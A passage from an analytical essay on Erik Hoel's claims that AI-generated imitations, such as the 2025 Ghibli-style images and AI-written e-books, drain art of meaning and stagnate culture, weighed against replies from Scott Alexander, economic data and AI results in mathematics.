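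Satiation also seems to affect mainly the repeated word. Hoel's demonstration relies on this, since readers must still understand his other words to follow him. If pictures work the same way, a flood of Ghibli imitations might spoil Ghibli but would not affect Rembrandt. Hoel says it drains "the entire human artistic endeavor", but that would require a flood of imitations in every style. This may be coming, since users were also making images in Lego, Pixar and *Simpsons* styles within days. However, people would see each style repeated less as the number of styles grew.

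Hoel says that near-copies are enough to wear out meaning, and illustrates this by slipping "Ghebli" in among the "Ghiblis". But a misspelt word is a poor model for a Ghiblified meme, because "Ghebli" has no content apart from its resemblance to "Ghibli", while the Disaster Girl meme keeps the girl's smile and the burning house in any style. The meaning Hoel finds in *Totoro* also lies outside its style. He writes that the threat of death haunts the film although nobody dies, and that adults can see this while children can't. A filter that softens family photos doesn't repeat that meaning, so it is hard to see how the filter could wear it out.

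Hoel's own family is another difficulty for his argument. His son picks the film every weekend, and "it's always Totoro". The children know the scenes by heart and jump on the couch acting them out. If repetition alone made a work lose its meaning, they should have lost interest long ago.

A proper test would show some people Ghibli imitations for several weeks and others none, then have both groups watch the same film. In the label experiments by Porter and Machery and by Haverals and Martin, nobody returned to an original after weeks of imitations. Events after March 2025 provide only weak evidence. Suzuki said he had expected everyone to get tired of the pictures quickly, and "sure enough, that's what's happened". Baseel says more cautiously that such posts seem to attract less attention now, while GamesRadar+ still called the images "increasingly popular" in August 2026. Suzuki is hardly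 neutral, and even if he is right, people tired of the imitations, not necessarily of the films.

One reader told Hoel that a glut of bad detective novels had not harmed Sherlock Holmes or Poirot, and that *The Lord of the Rings* had survived hundreds of worse versions. Another answered that nobody had ever seen thousands of versions of *The Lord of the Rings* in a few days. Hoel's reply was milder than his essay. He said that culture could survive AI if the models remained tools, and that his nightmare was a complete Ghibli production at the click of a button. He cited the printing press as a precedent, because he thinks it disenchanted people with Catholicism by letting them read the Bible for themselves. A reader replied that Catholicism still exists five centuries later and that Catholics still build cathedrals.

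### Alexander on ultramarine and opera

Scott Alexander, who had run the test with fifty pictures in 2024, replied to Hoel in an essay called "The Colors of Her Coat". The title comes from a description of the Virgin Mary in G. K. Chesterton's poem *The Ballad of the White Horse*. Medieval painters made their best blue, ultramarine, from a stone mined in Afghanistan, and the pigment cost about ten times as much as the stone. They kept it mostly for Mary's coat. A peasant might see slightly faded blues on lords and banners, but the perfect blue only in church. A German chemist synthesized ultramarine in the nineteenth century, and Yves Klein covered whole canvases in synthetic blue in the twentieth. Alexander admits he would probably frown at one of these canvases and walk past.

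Alexander finds the same pattern elsewhere. Hearing Enrico Caruso sing in Naples might once have been the highlight of someone's life, but after the phonograph a person could hear Caruso twenty times a day, and hearing him in person "would just be more Caruso". Photographers could produce a hundred accurate views of Paris in a day, which left less for painters of the city to do. Medieval pilgrims to Jerusalem sometimes fell into fits of rapture, but when Alexander visited, he stayed three days and then left for Tel Aviv to look at the architecture.

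Alexander attributes all this to hedonic adaptation, the fading of pleasure in something good as one gets used to it. It is slower and more general than semantic satiation, and it applies to coffee and to not dying of cholera as well as to art. It also doesn't depend on whether the work came from a mind, since Caruso himself sang on the record and meant every note. So if Alexander is right, abundance can make art less enjoyable without any machine imitation, and Hoel's worry about quantity doesn't depend on his worry about missing minds. Hoel could answer that the phonograph spread Caruso's own singing, while the filter spreads images Miyazaki never drew. That difference might matter for other reasons, but it doesn't explain why the original would become boring.

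Alexander still takes the losses seriously. He calls it "facile" to stop worrying about a technology because earlier ones also threatened people's sense of meaning, and he thinks some of the earlier losses were bad. He says he has lost "something deep and beautiful" because he can't marvel at hearing Caruso live, though he can't wish that nobody had invented the phonograph.

The usual consolations don't satisfy Alexander either. More music may make up for less intense music, but he would not trade one great love affair for a thousand pleasant one-night stands. Old forms may make room for new ones when they become cheap to produce, as mass-produced images and colour made Studio Ghibli possible. Alexander doubts that this must always happen, especially if AI becomes better than every human artist and can run in 100,000 copies. He tentatively settles on the idea that novelty has moved from individual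 works to history itself. Nobody alive will hear Caruso in Naples, but people now get to talk to an AI for the first time. That is little comfort to the next generation, who will have grown up with AI.

Alexander's practical advice is to pay attention. He writes that if someone can't enjoy *Totoro* after too many Ghiblified photos, "that's a skill issue". Chesterton claimed that a thousandth sunset could be as beautiful as the first, and Alexander suspects that Chesterton was accurately describing his own experience. In Alexander's account, the brain can give more weight to sensory input and less to its expectations. He says small children do this naturally, which is why they can enjoy the same book again and again, and adults can learn to do it through meditation or psilocybin.

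Alexander immediately qualifies this advice. Some people won't have the skill, he says, so nobody may dismiss a society-wide problem as a "skill issue", and he supports Hoel's search for a society-wide solution. The two therefore disagree less about the danger than about what a person can do in the meantime. Alexander's advice fits one of Hoel's mechanisms, because if meaning fades when attention moves to the surface of a work, a person may be able to move their attention back. But he mostly supports the advice with the testimony of unusual people, such as Chesterton and William Blake, who said he saw a heavenly host in the rising sun, and most people scrolling through a feed will not make that sort of effort.

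### Private worlds and fast food

Elton thinks Ghiblification "is not really about Studio Ghibli". Elton's essay draws on the Japanese theorist Hiroki Azuma, who wrote in 2001 about *otaku*, devoted fans of anime and video games. Azuma argued that these fans care little about a coherent story. They treat culture as a database and search it for elements that give them an emotional rush, such as cat ears or a certain hairstyle, no matter which series they come from. Elton sees the same habit in anyone who giggles at a Ghibli meme, and expects AI to cater to it by making a separate world for every user, so people no longer share a culture.

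This is nearly the opposite of Hoel's fear that everyone will see too much of one thing. The events of March 2025 fit that fear better, since millions of people were sharing the same joke in the same style. The fans Azuma describes are hard to explain with the theory of satiation, because they look for the same elements repeatedly and still enjoy them. Elton also predicted that Ghiblification would probably not be a fleeting trend, which Suzuki would dispute. Another of Hoel's readers remembered about six weeks when everyone seemed to have a *Simpsons*-style profile picture, and then got bored with it.

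The reader who compared AI art to fast food was more hopeful. European gourmets found American burgers ghastly when the burgers arrived after the war, but could not stop them spreading. Once fast food was everywhere, some people began to want food with a closer connection to its maker, and they went back to old cookbooks and their grandmothers. Now both kinds of food are easy to find, and the reader thought a similar mix was probably the best anyone could hope for with AI art.

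Others doubted that the recovery would reach many people. One expected human art to become a luxury for those rich enough to care. A playwright had been hearing for over a decade that digital life would make people crave live performance, but said that theatres were rapidly losing audiences.

The comparison also leaves out how artists learn. A reader recalled an article about why there were so few good portraits of Queen Elizabeth II, although she sat for one at least once a year. One explanation was that photography had reduced the demand for portraits, so fewer painters trained in portraiture and even the best of them were not very good. The same could happen to animation if AI takes over the ordinary work that young animators learn from. Audiences could love *Totoro* as much as ever, but hardly anyone would be able to make another film like it.

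## Essays of 2024 to 2026 on cheap content and cultural stagnation

A year before the Ghibli images, Hoel had already declared that "the semantic apocalypse is here". He was prompted by "workbooks" sold on Amazon as companions to his nonfiction book *The World Behind the World*. In *Here lies the internet, murdered by generative AI* (2024), he complained that someone had apparently fed the book to an AI and put the nonsensical summaries on sale for $9.99 under invented authors' names. A workbook like this costs a few cents to make, so a single confused buyer makes it profitable.

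### Cheaper, not better

Hoel thinks AI replaces writers because it costs so much less, even when the results are bad. Many people had feared that it would replace them by writing better. The news site Futurism caught Sports Illustrated publishing articles by "Drew Ortiz", who did not exist and whose AI-generated portrait had been for sale on a website. One Ortiz article warned that volleyball is tricky to get into "without an actual ball to practice with".

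Hoel worries most about toddlers. YouTube carries AI-generated "educational" videos in which characters come and go and the plots make no sense, and some have tens of millions of views. One channel made $1.2 million. Hoel suggests that stories made by people contain "cognitive micro-nutrients", such as cohesive plots, that a growing mind needs. He has no evidence for this and admits that nobody knows the effects. If incoherence causes the harm, better models should reduce it, but his 2019 argument against AI art would apply equally to a coherent video.

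Hoel uses the tragedy of the commons, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin described in *Science* in 1968, to explain why nobody stops publishing cheap AI text. Herdsmen who share a pasture each keep all the profit from an extra cow but bear only part of the damage from overgrazing, so they keep adding cows until the pasture fails. Hardin applied the same reasoning to pollution, since a factory's share of the harm from its waste is smaller than the cost of cleaning it. On the internet, whoever publishes the AI text gets the clicks, and everyone who uses a search engine has to put up with the clutter. Hoel faults OpenAI for missing this in 2019. OpenAI warned of malicious "actors" when it announced GPT-2, but ordinary users turned out to do similar damage without malice.

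Hardin thought such problems had no technical solution, so Hoel calls for a "Clean Internet Act", modelled on the Clean Air Act, though he doesn't say what it would forbid. In January 2025 he made a more definite proposal, an executive order on watermarks, hidden signals in AI output that software can recognise. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act requires companies to make their systems' output recognisable to software. But a label helps only if the audience sees it. Amazon makes authors disclose AI-generated text but does not tell shoppers, as Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) note in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*.

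### Ten million e-books

The economists Reimers and Waldfogel also provide the best available test of Hoel's claim about a flood. They used Amazon's search pages to count new English-language e-books in every category. Releases held at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. In travel, the busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many new titles as the busiest month of 2022.

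Reimers and Waldfogel then ran previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through an AI detector made by Pangram Labs, and classed a book as AI if the detector found any AI text in its preview. The share of AI books was close to zero until 2022, then rose to 30 per cent in 2023, 45 per cent in 2024 and more than 60 per cent during 2025. A comparison they cite found this detector almost perfect on medium and long texts, although Hoel had written in 2024 that nobody can detect AI output reliably. So there was a flood, at least on Amazon, but it does not show up in the number of ISBNs, the identifying codes that traditional publishers obtain for their books, which fell between 2023 and 2024.

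The AI books were cheaper but not better. They cost an average of $7.93, against $16.53 for the others. Reimers and Waldfogel measured quality by the number of ratings a book had received, adjusted for its time on sale. AI books got about 61 per cent fewer ratings than human books from the same category and month, and their star ratings were lower too. Much of the gap in the number of ratings exists because less successful authors are more likely to use AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained, and it shrank between 2023 and 2025.

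The result that seems worst for Hoel is that AI books made readers better off. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that they raised consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by about 7 per cent in 2025. In their model, surplus is proportional to

ln(1 + (Σ e^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ))

Here δ is a book's appeal, which they infer from its usage, and σ reflects how closely books substitute for one another. The sum runs over every book on offer, and each extra book makes it larger, so adding AI books to a fixed set of human ones can never lower the surplus. The model can show that the benefit is small for such a huge increase in titles, but it has no term for the harm Hoel describes, the time and patience people lose sorting through rubbish. And because they infer appeal from what people buy, someone tricked into buying a fake workbook counts as someone who wanted one.

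Other findings are harder for Hoel to explain away. The number of human-written books and their usage stayed about the same, and authors who had been active before ChatGPT published more than before. If AI books were polluting the market, human books should have lost readers or their authors should have given up. Images may be different. Reimers and Waldfogel cite three earlier studies that found AI crowding out human work. In one of them, Kim, Jin and Lee found that established creators of anime- and manga-style art produced less after image generators arrived. This finding is more relevant to the worry about young animators than anything known about Ghibli's audience.

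Despite the extra titles, the 200 most-used new releases in each category and month were no better than before. The improvement came among lower-ranked books. In his early 2026 essay "Bits in, bits out", Hoel wrote that good writing is scarce, although one might have expected AI to produce a glut of it. The Amazon figures also show no glut of good books at the top, but they don't show that good books have become scarcer.

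### From the overfitted brain to the overfitted culture

In *Our overfitted century* (December 2025), Hoel turned from the amount of bad work to the lack of variety in all work. He took his main idea from machine learning. A model is overfitted when it has learned its examples so closely that it handles new cases badly, like a student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam.

Hoel had already applied this idea to the brain in a 2021 paper in *Patterns*, which proposed that dreams exist to prevent overfitting. The brain can't stop learning during the day, but most days are repetitive, so it adjusts too closely to routine. Dreams supply strange variations on waking life, which keep what the brain has learned general enough to use in new situations.

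He now suggests treating a culture as a very large brain that constantly learns from sales, views and clicks. If it overfits, its products should become more and more alike. He compares this to "mode collapse", a fault in an older kind of image generator in which one network makes pictures and another judges them. If the second network becomes too sensitive, the first makes only a few safe pictures that always pass. Hoel thinks the financing of big films has become similarly oversensitive to box-office figures, so studios keep making superhero franchises. He blames wind tunnels for cars that all look the same, and the instant feedback of social media, together with cheap plastic surgery, for "Instagram face". He also suspects that the change from human editors to algorithmic feeds was a major cause of this sameness.

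Model collapse happens when models train repeatedly on the output of other models. Hoel quotes the writer Megan Agathon, who summarizes experiments by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in which quality fell and rare patterns disappeared. Hoel thinks something similar was happening to culture before AI, because people spent so much of their lives watching television that they began to make new stories out of old ones.

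Hoel accused generative AI of murder in his 2024 title, but here he writes that "we cannot blame AI for our cultural stagnation", since ChatGPT had only just turned three. He argues that AI accelerates a process that began in the late twentieth century. The lack of a mind behind AI's output therefore matters much less, because people make the superhero films. Hoel even thinks machines might have helped if they had stayed as odd as the early GPT models. When the writer Sam Kriss tried to produce a novel with one, it generated chapter titles such as "The Wetness of the Potatoes", and text like that might have served as the dreams of an overfitted culture. Hoel had called such output empty syntax in 2019, so if it can do a culture good, emptiness is a separate problem from sameness.

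### Other explanations of stagnation

Hoel's evidence is pictures of similar brand names, book covers, video thumbnails and faces, and he admits that a handful of images can't prove the point. He had planned to give more evidence in a book, but publishers rejected the proposal. Anyone could also collect lookalikes from the 1950s, so a real test would require taking random samples of covers or songs from each decade and measuring how much they vary.

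An overfitted model succeeds on familiar cases and fails on new ones. Even a measured loss of variety would not establish overfitting, because a model that is too simple for its data also produces much the same output for every input. Hoel would need to show, for example, that the studios that follow box-office data most closely do worst when audiences' tastes change.

Other writers offer simpler explanations. Adam Mastroianni, whose essay "The Decline of Deviance" supplied most of the pictures, thinks life has become too comfortable to risk. Young people take up fewer of the old vices. Almost half of American high-school students had tried cannabis in the late 1990s, and 30 per cent have now. The eccentrics who used to invent new kinds of music and film may have disappeared along with the other risk-takers. In *Blank Space*, David Marx blames the internet for a drift towards uniformity and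 commercialism, according to a review by Noah Smith that Hoel quotes. Others blame long copyright terms or the few companies that own most of the music and film business. Katherine Dee thinks critics overlook new forms, such as the online personality whose posts over several years add up to a work of art.

Hoel replies that these accounts may describe the same thing at different levels, as a scientist can describe vision in terms of either its purpose or its neurons. But they imply different remedies. Shorter copyright terms would reduce the incentive to make sequels, but they would not bring back the eccentrics Mastroianni describes. Hoel advises building "walled gardens", small groups cut off from global culture, where something odd has time to develop.

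Researchers also dispute how serious model collapse is. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoid it if each generation trains on the original human data as well as the new synthetic data. Hoel mentions the debate in a footnote and doubts that it affects his argument, since collapse can be partial. Still, it matters whether culture retains old work the way those models retain human data. Libraries keep the old books, which suggests that it does. But keeping them won't help much if people stop reading them, and Ted Gioia, whom Hoel quotes, no longer hears anyone say they are reading Updike, Bellow or Ellison.

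### Hoel's other fears about AI

Hoel also changed his mind about AI's other risks. He worried most when GPT-4 came out in 2023, and EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* presents him as warning of a threat to the whole species. By early 2026, a reader of "Bits in, bits out" had noticed that he seemed much calmer, even about gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses this term for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as institutions come to need people less.

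Hoel answered that he now considered both extinction and disempowerment less likely, because people had far more experience with these systems. The cultural problems, however, had become "glaringly obvious", and he thought the early warnings about them had "a better track record" than the warnings about extinction. The comparison is not quite fair, because cultural damage is visible while it happens, but a correct warning of extinction would look mistaken until extinction happened. Kulveit and colleagues include artistic creation among the activities in which machines will displace people, so the harm Hoel sees could be an early part of the disempowerment he now considers less likely.

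His calm didn't last. In the subtitle of *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment*, published on 15 September 2026, Hoel called for a ban on "smart machines making smarter machines". That November, in *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI*, he compared AI to a cuckoo chick that may push humanity out of the nest "an inch at a time". In December, in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, he introduced a paper he wrote with Anthony Aguirre, in which they argue that current AIs are not legal persons.

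The November essay is mostly about safety, but it also has a consequence for art. Hoel says the case for AI consciousness has "objectively gotten stronger in the past year", though he says he does not think ChatGPT is conscious. He proposes building "qualiaphobic" systems, which no theory of consciousness could count as conscious. His 2022 definition of art requires a conscious maker, and at the time he could dismiss DALL-E in a footnote. Work made by a qualiaphobic system alone could not meet that definition, but other systems would be harder for him to dismiss than DALL-E was in 2022.

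### Working in secret

In "Culture Becomes a Dark Forest" (9 September 2026), Hoel predicts that scientists and writers will have to hide their unfinished work. The title comes from a novel by Liu Cixin in which civilisations hide from one another because any that reveals itself is soon destroyed.

His example is a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on it for about a year, using AI as a tool, when OpenAI announced its own solution. They had been putting their drafts into OpenAI's coding program. Buckmaster asked whether the company had trained its model on them, and wrote that he got no answer. OpenAI denies seeing the work and says Buckmaster's recent prompts could not have influenced the model, as Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026).

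Scientists have always worried about rivals publishing first. Hoel thinks this danger used to be limited because a rival had to put in the same effort and would at least gain similar insights. Now a prompt can produce "an almost-as-good version" of what someone else is struggling to make great. He compares human culture to crop rotation, which can go on forever, and AI to slash-and-burn farming.

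One disputed case in mathematics is weak evidence about novelists, and if OpenAI is right, nobody's work was taken. But people may start hiding their work just because they fear it will be. One reader, who makes online calculators for games, described the stress after someone used AI to build the same tool within days of a game's release. The reader pointed out that the other person had no need to copy. Hoel's remedy for stagnation, a walled garden, was also a kind of withdrawal, though its members can at least show each other their work.

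### Mathematics and the claim that AI only imitates

The Navier–Stokes result is also awkward for Hoel's earlier claims about AI. In 2019 he had called neural networks "pattern completers, not pattern inventors". In "Bits in, bits out" he sketched a conservative forecast in which the hundred best mathematics papers of 2030 would not look spectacularly different from those of 2020. When a reader suggested that mathematics might be a special case because computers can check the answers, Hoel replied that it was "no different from writing" and that AI had just reached the mathematicians later. In May 2026, when OpenAI's models were solving problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Hoel self-mockingly subtitled his essay on the subject "100% pure human copium" (slang for a comforting excuse). As late as August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026)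 described the Erdős problems as the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes.

The conservative forecast already looks wrong. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. At least three are important enough to win Fields Medals, the highest honour in mathematics. Each cost roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI withdrew three proofs, but 42 per cent of the results came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the others are general proofs, which need an argument.

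In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes of the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, and has no doubt that mathematicians who understood them could use them to do new things. Terence Tao, as Hoel reports in the dark forest essay, is less sure that automated proofs offer the insight that usually comes with a human one. He calls automated proofs "odorless". He also calls open problems a "non-renewable resource", because once a machine has solved a problem, the problem can no longer lead people to the ideas they would have had while solving it. Both men care about human understanding, but a proof can contain a new idea before anyone has understood it.

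Hoel could fall back on his other claim from 2019, that networks "can never begin, but they can always finish". In its support, people posed these problems, and Buckmaster credits the basic idea behind his own Navier–Stokes work to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. But if finishing includes finding an argument that had escaped everyone for decades, it is no longer imitation in any ordinary sense. Finishing would also cover much of what human mathematicians do, and painters who worked on commission didn't begin in this sense either.

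This success doesn't carry over directly to art. In mathematics, a model can try thousands of proofs while a program checks them, and training can then strengthen whatever led to the valid ones. The model learns from what is true as well as from what people have written, so it can go beyond its examples. No program can check whether a poem is good. Developers can train a model on readers' ratings instead, but that teaches it to please the raters, and Hoel blames mode collapse on an oversensitive judge. So the reader's distinction between checkable and uncheckable work, which Hoel rejected, is now his best defence. The blind tests with poems and prose don't settle the matter, because the machines were told to imitate existing authors. A fairer test of invention would be to ask a model for a style that nobody had used before and see whether other writers wanted to take it up.
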